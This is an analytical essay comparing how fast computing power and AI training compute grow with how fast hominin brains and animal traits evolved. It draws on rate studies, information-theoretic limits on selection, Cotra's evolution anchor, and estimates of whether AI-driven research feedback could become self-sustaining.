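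The number of parameters in a neural network may be the closest match to brain size, because parameters loosely resemble the connections between neurons. AlexNet had 60 million in 2012, and Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion in 2024. At that rate, the number doubled every 11 months, 1.8 million times faster than hominin brain size did. The comparison is rough because the two networks do different jobs.

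### What size leaves out

These ratios compare growth in brain size and computing power. They measure progress in intelligence only if both quantities track ability reasonably well.

Brain volumes in living primates range from 1.6 millilitres in mouse lemurs to well over 1,000 in humans. Miller and colleagues cite studies in which absolute volume predicted cognitive ability better than measures adjusted for body size. But part of a large animal's brain serves its large body. For example, signals have farther to travel, which requires thicker nerve fibres that take up space without adding neurons.

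Within the human lineage, brain size is a poorer guide to ability. Tattersall and colleagues point out that hominins began making stone tools, which today's wild apes can't do, before about 2.8 million years ago, without any accompanying increase in brain size. One possible early toolmaker, *Australopithecus garhi*, had a brain of 450 millilitres, while its older relative *Australopithecus afarensis* averaged 446. In their data, average brain size has since fallen 11%, from 1,499 millilitres in ice-age *Homo sapiens* to 1,330 today, while people developed farming, writing and science. The ice-age average comes from only 29 skulls, and Gingerich calls the decline slight, but neither source suggests that brains grew in this period.

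Computing power is no better a measure of ability, as Moravec's robots illustrate. By his table, the computers of 1980 fell between amphibians and small mammals. The Stanford Cart, a robot controlled by such a computer, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, and Moravec compared its performance to a slug's. By 2000 computers had as many bits as an ape has neurons, but he described that year's robots as "guppylike". If we compare behaviour instead, robots went from the level of the first animals with nervous systems, about 550 million years ago, to that of early fish, about 470 million years ago, between 1970 and 2000. That is about 2.7 million times as fast as evolution, though a modern guppy may be a poor substitute for the first fish.

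Moravec also estimated how much computing power it would take to imitate a human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement in about a million image regions ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so he estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. He then scaled this up by the brain's mass to get 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, which he called a "risky extrapolation". An H100 GPU performs almost ten times as many 16-bit operations per second, but nobody has made one do everything a brain does.

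Training compute is an even less direct measure of ability, because it measures the work that went into a model. It is more like an animal's learning, or the selection that shaped its ancestors, than the size of its brain. The most powerful models of 2025 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, which is almost 11 doublings. Hominin brain size has doubled less than twice in the past three million years. We have no common test to compare the two gains in ability. If one doubling of brain size added as much ability as ten doublings of training compute, the ratio of 3.9 million would fall to 390,000.

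### Rates that depend on the interval

Gingerich found that evolutionary rates depend heavily on the time between the two measurements. This is a more basic problem with the comparison, and it applies even to brain size alone.

Gingerich measured rates in haldanes, a unit named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals in a population typically differ from the average, per generation. From the weights of more than 2,500 modern brains, he took the standard deviation to be 0.10 logarithmic units, or about 10% of brain size. With generations of 25 years, the long-run growth of 0.416 units per million years is 4.16 standard deviations in 40,000 generations, or about 0.0001 haldanes.

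He then compared every age in the record with every other age, which gave 4,747 separate rates. Rates over short intervals were far higher than rates over long ones. On average they followed the curve

rate = 0.152 × t^(−0.712)

where t is the interval in generations. Over 1,000 generations, the typical rate is 0.0011 haldanes, and over 100,000 generations it is only 0.00004. If brains had grown steadily, the exponent would be 0, because the rate would be the same over any interval. Random changes would give −0.5, and fluctuation around a fixed size would give −1. The measured exponent falls between the last two, which means that most short-term changes later reversed.

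For an interval of one generation, the curve gives 0.152 haldanes, about 1,500 times the long-run rate. This allows a hypothetical calculation. Doubling brain volume takes 0.693 ÷ 0.10 = 6.9 standard deviations. If every generation had added 0.152 standard deviations in the same direction, this would have taken

6.9 ÷ 0.152 = 46 generations, or about 1,100 years

Gingerich had to infer the single-generation rate by extending his curve, because researchers have not tracked endocranial volume from one generation to the next, even in modern humans. If selection had kept up this pace in one direction for the whole record, brains would have changed by 19,000 standard deviations. Steps of the same size in random directions would typically have produced a net change of about 54 standard deviations. The actual change was smaller still, at 13, even though the human brain is a famous example of growth.

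The single-step rate may also be too high. There are on average only two or three skulls for each age, and two people from the same population differ in brain size by about 1.1 standard deviations, so two skulls from slightly different dates can suggest rapid evolution when the population did not change. Dating errors have a similar effect. When Gingerich averaged the skulls in steps of 100,000 years, the inferred rate fell from 0.152 to 0.009 haldanes, at which a doubling would take 19,000 years. But the higher figure is close to the median of 814 single-step rates that biologists have measured in living populations, so it is plausible as a typical rate for animal traits, even if it is too high for hominin brains.

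The ratio between computing and evolution therefore depends mainly on the biological rate we choose:

| Biological growth | Doubling time (years) | Price-performance is faster by | Training compute is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, largest nervous systems | 20 million | 12 million | 47 million |
| Hominin brains since *Sahelanthropus* | 3.4 million | 2 million | 8 million |
| Gingerich, long-run rate | 1.67 million | 960,000 | 3.9 million |
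| Gingerich, growth phases only | 620,000 | 360,000 | 1.4 million |
| Hypothetical, single-step rate from 100,000-year averages | 19,000 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| Hypothetical, single-step rate from all ages | 1,100 | 660 | 2,600 |

The first four rows describe growth that took place and persisted, so they suit a claim about how quickly evolution built large brains. They support the word "millions", or nearly so. The last two rows are closer to how quickly a trait can change when nothing holds it back. By that measure, the gap shrinks to thousands or less, and a long-run rate reflects how seldom evolution moved in one direction more than it reflects evolution's speed.

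Growth in computing would also look slower if we could measure it over longer intervals. Doubling every 1.7 years for a thousand years would multiply price-performance by more than 10^170, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so growth must slow or stop long before then. People usually compare a few exceptional years of computing with millions of years of evolution, including all the periods when brains did not grow.

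### Comparing human technology with animals over equal intervals

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, shows how to make a fairer comparison. He wanted to know whether human technology changes faster than animal bodies, which researchers had generally assumed without testing. He collected 573 rates from archaeology, such as changes in the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates for animals, from both fossils and living populations. Because archaeologists rarely report standard deviations, he used another unit, the darwin:

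rate in darwins = ln(final size ÷ initial size) ÷ time in millions of years

Gingerich's long-run rate for brains is 0.416 darwins. Price-performance is growing at 399,000 darwins and training compute at 1.6 million.

Rates for technology also fell over longer intervals, but less steeply than rates for animals. Over one year, a typical technology changed at 21,989 darwins and a typical animal trait at 14,707, so technology was 1.5 times faster. Over 1,000 years, the rates were 349 and 61 darwins, so technology was almost six times faster. Perreault thinks he may have underestimated how fast technology changes over short intervals. When a tool changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the same people redesigned it or newcomers brought a different one, so such cases tend to be left out of the data.

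Individual rates for animals and technology overlapped widely. The fastest animal rate was 298,000 darwins, not far below today's rate for price-performance. The fastest technology rate, for iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan, was 615,000 darwins, which is above the price-performance rate. These extremes presumably come from short intervals and did not last, but they show that a high yearly rate is not unusual in itself. Computing is unusual because it has kept up its pace for decades.

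The next table uses Perreault's fitted curve for animals to compare computing with the typical animal rate over the same number of years.

| Quantity | Interval (years) | Growth (darwins) | Typical animal trait over the same interval (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance since 2023 | 3 | 399,000 | 6,000 | 66 |
| Training compute since 2020 | 6 | 1,600,000 | 3,500 | 460 |
| Training compute, Perceptron to GPT-4 | 66 | 680,000 | 520 | 1,300 |

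Computing is still much faster, but by a factor of tens to about a thousand instead of millions. Even these ratios may be too high for a comparison with brain volume, because most animal traits in such studies are lengths. An animal that grows by 1% in length, width and height grows by about 3% in volume, so the ratios would be about a third as large. Perreault also warns that some short-term changes in animals may reflect diet or other living conditions rather than inherited change, which would make evolution look faster than it was. The ratio rises with the interval because computing kept growing in one direction while most changes in animals reversed.

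A later study found no clear difference between how fast culture and animals change. A group at Imperial College London, led by Ben Lambert and including the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi, measured changes in four kinds of cultural product. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the samples were 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models sold from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from the nineteenth century and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. The group compared changes in traits such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the topics of novels with well-known cases of rapid evolution in the wild, including Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands and the scarlet tiger moth.

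The cultural products changed about as fast as the animals. Many traits varied a lot from year to year but returned to a slowly moving average. A passage quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly* attributes the lack of long-term change to "some constraining force". Leroi suspects this force is people's liking for the familiar. For example, loud guitars fall out of fashion and then sound fresh again.

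This result and Perreault's answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault said that the animals in the new study reproduce about once a year, and that the relevant comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural products changed faster than human biology, but he defended the comparison with short-lived animals because new songs also inspire others within about a year.

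Perreault's point applies to chips as well. NVIDIA has introduced a new design about every two years since 2020, while a human generation lasts about 25 years. Price-performance therefore grows about 77,000 times as fast per generation as hominin brains did in the long run, compared with 960,000 times as fast per year. It grows about 50 times as fast per generation as brains would at the single-step rate of 0.152 haldanes.

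Lambert's group had no data on computers or phones. Leroi told Inside Science that computers "would almost certainly" be evolving very fast compared with animals, and the growth rates of chips support this. His study shows that human invention alone does not guarantee such speed. Companies engineer cars and compete to improve them, yet over 60 years the cars' measured traits changed about as fast as those of finches. The difference in speed from biological evolution is much larger for computing than for arrowheads, novels or cars.

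## Theories of why evolution is slow and engineering fast

Natural selection acts on one result per individual, the number of its surviving offspring. That number sums up a whole life and does not separate the genes that helped from those that did not. Several researchers have used this fact to calculate how much information selection can add to a genome in one generation.

### How much one generation can add

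The unit of information is the bit, one choice between two equally likely options. If a pair has 16 children and only two survive, selection keeps one child in eight. That takes three such choices, so it adds at most three bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives this example in his 2007 essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and traces the argument to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a general version that he first published in 1995:

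bits per generation < log₂(offspring per pair ÷ 2)

The limit is one bit with four offspring per pair and two bits with eight. All traits under selection share this total, so only part of it goes to the brain.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay found a far higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, it gains on the order of √G bits.

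The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If the G positions start at random, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of √G ÷ 2. Keeping the better half of a bell curve raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Recombination then restores most of the variation, so selection can raise the average again. For the human genome, Worden takes G to be about 10^8, which makes √G 10,000 and the gain from the first round of selection about 4,000 good positions.

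Counting every extra good position as a bit overstates the early gains, however. A genome in which 50.004% of the positions are good says hardly more about the ideal genome than a random one does. In information theory, the amount it holds is roughly

2.9 × G × (share of good positions − 0.5)²

which is about half a bit after the first generation. The amount grows with the square of the shift, so it soon becomes large. After 1,000 generations about 53% of the positions are good and the genome holds some 280,000 bits. That is an average of 280 per generation, still far above Worden's limit.

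Worden rejects MacKay's result because it assumes that the effects of genes are additive. He argues that every enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions has to work, so fitness is at least a product of many terms. This alone is only a weak objection, because ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of its terms' logarithms. A stronger objection is that the effect of one gene often depends on which others are present.

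*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard model that shows how much interactions between positions in a genome can limit evolution. The model genome has five million positions, each with four possible letters. If the positions do not interact, selection changes about 75% of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every position affects all the others, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change does harm, and nearly the whole genome is still random. Real genes interact, but presumably much less than in this extreme case.

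Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

bits per generation ≤ k × population size × C

Here k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is the average of w × log₂ w over the population, where w is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If half the individuals have twice the average and the rest have none, C is one bit. When the differences are small, C is roughly the variance of w divided by 1.4.

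Hledík and colleagues explain that population size does not appear in Worden's limit because Worden and Kimura left out chance. In a finite population, one variant of a gene eventually takes over even without selection. Selection only has to make the better variant more likely to take over, and it can do this slightly at thousands of positions with very little inequality in reproduction. The group simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions, where the good variant at each position raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per position against mutation, but this added up to 88 bits, with a fitness variance of 0.0017.

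### Two million years of hominins

A worked example shows how these limits differ. Worden dates the rapid enlargement of the human brain to the last two million years, which is 80,000 generations at 25 years each. (His paper gives 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long.) The table uses his population figure of about 10,000 breeding individuals, which he cites for early *Homo sapiens*.

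| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, with a tenth of a bit going to the brain | 0.1 | 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte) |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 | 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) |
| Upper limit of Hledík and colleagues, fitness variance of 0.01 | 144 | 11.5 million bits (1.4 megabytes) |
| MacKay, G = 10^8 | up to 10,000 | 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) |

The last total is the whole genome in MacKay's model, which would be full after about 25,000 generations. The first row covers only the brain, while the other three cover all traits.

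Worden concludes that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new compared with other primates, and that its growth mainly added more of the same circuits. If he is right, evolution produced the human brain largely by enlarging an ape's, much as developers enlarged neural networks. The limits in the third and fourth rows would allow far more new design, so his conclusion depends on which limit applies. I would put little weight on it until someone can measure how strongly the relevant genes interact.

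A 70-billion-parameter AI model takes up 140 gigabytes, about 11,000 times as much as even the largest total. Both the model's parameters and DNA contain less useful information than their size suggests. Peck and Waxman put the human genome at about 700 megabytes, of which selection visibly protects at least 7%, or 49 megabytes. They consider even this count unreliable, because in their extreme case selection protects every position of a nearly random genome.

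### Selection and gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters at once based on how each one affects the error. A program could measure these effects by changing one parameter at a time and running the network again, but 70 billion parameters would take 70 billion runs. Backpropagation, which works backwards from the error, calculates all the effects with about twice the arithmetic of a single run.

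A mutation resembles a step in a random direction. In a space with n parameters, the part of such a step that points in the best direction is typically about 1/√n of its length. With 70 billion parameters, this is one part in 265,000. Evolution partly compensates because selection acts on many individuals in parallel and recombination can bring their beneficial mutations together.

Gradient descent also gets more feedback than evolution. A language model predicts every token in its training text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each correct answer supplies up to 17 bits. Most tokens supply less because they are easier to guess, but the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example still has about 2.7 bits of uncertainty per token even after training on 15 trillion tokens. Worden's limit allows a hominin species a bit or two in 25 years.

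An important advantage of selection is that it works on anything that reproduces with inherited differences. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and it doesn't change the network's design. Researchers choose the design, often by trying several versions and keeping the best. This resembles selection more closely, though researchers can reason about what to try next.

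### Copying and pooling what models learn

Animals also learn during their lives, but they do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, has argued since 2023 that digital models have a decisive advantage in sharing what they learn. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then combine what they learned by averaging their parameter changes. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to describe what they know in sentences, which Hinton estimates carry about a hundred bits each.

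One set of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model, with 16 bits for each parameter, is 1.1 trillion bits. At Hinton's figure of a hundred bits per sentence, a person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,800 years to convey that many bits. The corrections are noisy and repetitive, so the real gap is smaller, but it would still be large.

Only some of these advantages require fast chips. Copying a finished model takes little more than storage and a network connection. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 140 gigabytes in 19 minutes, a negligible time compared with a human generation. The procedure for calculating the slopes works on any computer and was decades old when Ciresan and colleagues ran it on a GPU in 2010.

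Pooling during training requires a fast connection because it happens repeatedly. If a run exchanges corrections 100,000 times, the transfers alone take three and a half years at one gigabit per second, but under nine hours at the 450 gigabytes per second of an H100's NVLink connection. Training also requires fast arithmetic. Each step of gradient descent is far more useful than a random one, but a large model still needs so many steps that a single H100 would take centuries.

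### What it would cost to repeat evolution

If AI had overtaken evolution by doing the same search on faster machines, developers would have used a comparable amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that amount in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her evolution anchor counts the work of every nervous system from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. She assumed that, on average, 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that a typical one had a nervous system like that of a tiny worm, equivalent to about 10^4 FLOP/s:

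10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The last factor represents about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds. The other two factors are much less certain.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's list, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The anchor is 200 trillion times larger. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take more than 20 years to reach the anchor. If the growth came only from price-performance, which improves 49% a year, it would take more than 80 years.

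Today's machines also don't compute faster than the animals did. Under Cotra's assumptions, the world's nervous systems together performed 10^25 FLOP/s. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, performs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 40% of its peak. That is about 17,000 times slower, so it would need about five trillion years to repeat the search.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Their results spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, mostly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The calculation also leaves out the bodies and environment that a simulation would have to include. However, engineers trying to build intelligence could skip much of the work, because evolution was not directed at producing it.

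Even if Cotra's figure is a million times too high, repeating evolution would take 200 million times as much computation as Grok 4 did. Much of the difference in speed must therefore come from better search and from training data that people had already produced, rather than from brute force. Chips made it affordable to use such search and data, but the earlier ratios in the millions do not measure how much faster chips can search than evolution did. The comparison also assumes that current AI's abilities fairly match what evolution achieved, which is doubtful for physical skills.

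### Why our own existence says little about the odds

Shulman and Bostrom raised a deeper problem with using evolution as evidence. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the observers on that planet would find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same if intelligence evolved on every suitable planet, so they cannot tell from their own existence which is the case.

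The anchor is the cost of one attempt that succeeded. If a search like Earth's succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is

10^41 FLOP ÷ p

so with odds of one in a million, it would be 10^47. This follows only for someone who reruns evolution and waits for luck. Engineers can study brains that already exist, and may not need the unlikely steps at all.

Other animals provide better evidence, because human observers would exist whether or not crows and octopuses were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Both lineages later produced animals that solve problems and learn quickly, so this much intelligence was probably not a fluke. There is no similar evidence for language and technology, which appeared in only one lineage.

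Our estimate of how likely it is that evolution was lucky also depends on how we reason about being observers. On one view, we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with many observers, which favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. On another, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers that exist, and then our existence does not favour either easy or lucky evolution. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, so better estimates of animal numbers cannot remove all the uncertainty in the anchor.

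### Can the two kinds of computation be compared?

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected biological forecasts of AI. He argued that brains, evolution and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating what the others need. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI became possible once computers could draw 20 watts. Better knowledge of how to build intelligence could also cut the computation needed by an enormous factor.

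Others reply that ranking by total training compute still puts both animals and artificial networks in roughly the right order. They estimate an animal's training compute by multiplying the connections in its brain by the signals each can pass per second and by the seconds the animal takes to mature. For a human, about 10^14 connections, 100 signals a second per connection and 30 years to maturity give 10^25 operations. The animal figures here are rounded because these estimates are rough.

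| System | Operations up to maturity or in training |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |

The order is plausible within each group but much less so between them, since a bee can fly and find its way home while AlexNet can only label photographs. The order also depends on the choice of 100 signals a second. Neurons fire about once a second on average, and using that rate would move humans below GPT-3. Better algorithms also change the order. Developers can now match GPT-2 with 700 times less training than in 2019, so ranking by compute works only for systems built by similar methods.

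Yudkowsky's objection seems right about using such totals to predict when AI will reach a given level. It weakens the argument about brute force less, because that argument needs only the conclusion that current training is far from a rerun of evolution. The reply also fails to defend the evolution anchor, because it compares a model's training with one animal's lifetime and leaves out the evolution that produced the brain, which accounts for most of the 10^41.

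### Whether text passes on evolution's work

Evolution has shaped how a newborn's brain grows and learns, so the brain does not start as a random network. A language model starts with random parameters but trains on text written by people with evolved brains. The model may therefore get the results of evolution without having to evolve itself.

Genes can pass on only a limited amount of information. *Genetic Bottleneck and the Emergence of High Intelligence by Scaling-out* (Khan, Saravanan and Venkatesan, 2024) points out that a roundworm's genome is large enough to list every possible connection between its 302 neurons. A human brain has about 10^14 connections, but the human genome holds only six billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 connections. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience and from other people. The paper describes language, writing and libraries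 as extensions of memory that eventually became training data for language models. Its numbers are imprecise, but the idea does not depend on them.

Most of what text passes on directly is thus culture. People developed mathematics, medicine and law over a few thousand years, long after human brains had stopped growing. Evolution contributed less directly, by producing the brains that could invent these things and write them down. A model trained on the text can learn a method of proof without repeating the evolution of the human brain or the failed attempts that came before the proof.

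This helps explain the uneven abilities of AI systems. They became good early at tasks that people describe in writing, while robots took much longer to move as well as animals do. People rarely write down how they keep their balance, and could not describe it fully if they tried.

AI systems do not always need human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, because a program can play millions of games and use the rules to determine who won. Reasoning models learn partly in the same way, from problems whose answers a program can check. Both still depend on human knowledge, since people wrote the rules, the problems and the checking programs.

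A comparison that dates AI from 2010 therefore leaves out most of the time it took to produce the knowledge in the models. Sweeney made this point when he wrote that developers were building on earlier progress. The growth rates of the last fifteen years measure how fast engineers could use existing knowledge, not how fast they could have created it.

### When AI improves AI

Sweeney also expected AI to speed up its own development, producing a "stacked exponential". Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. This requires that

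return to research × gain in research per point × points per algorithmic gain > 1

The first term is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple every year, so it equals 1. The second is how much research effort rises, in proportion, with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many points a given improvement in algorithms adds, for which they use 6.5 per unit of the natural logarithm. The feedback sustains itself if one point raises research productivity by more than

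1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15, or 15%

The actual gain seems to be lower. In a survey by Anthropic, staff reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. The gain per point is then

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

and the product of the three terms is 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Speeding up staff also speeds up only part of research, since experiments still take compute. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the product between 0.14 and 0.28.

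Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At a constant strength of 0.56, it would eventually multiply the growth from other sources by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. But growth would then stay at that higher rate instead of continuing to accelerate.

The threshold is uncertain. It equals the growth rate of research effort (ln 3, or 1.1) divided by the points that better algorithms add each year. The 15% estimate implies that algorithms add about 7 points a year, half the recent pace of 14. If fivefold growth in compute accounts for 10.5 of the 14 points, as it would at 6.5 points per unit, algorithms add only 3.5 and the threshold rises to 31%. If algorithms accounted for all 14 points, the threshold would fall to 8%, just below the 9% estimate. By this calculation, a self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely at present but still possible.

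Two reports suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while the company's 2025 models did so 50% of the time. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither measured how much faster algorithms improved as a result.

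The acceleration could also be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's peak speed, AI can at most double its efficiency. If AI speeds up only one part of the work, the slower parts soon limit the overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strongest gains where a computer can easily check the result, as in software and mathematics, and those gains might not carry over to the rest of the economy.

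Chips can strengthen the feedback because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This can speed up progress even if algorithms do not improve. Chips can also limit the feedback, because finding and using better algorithms takes compute. Faster research by AI does not by itself supply the power connections and memory factories needed for more compute. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.
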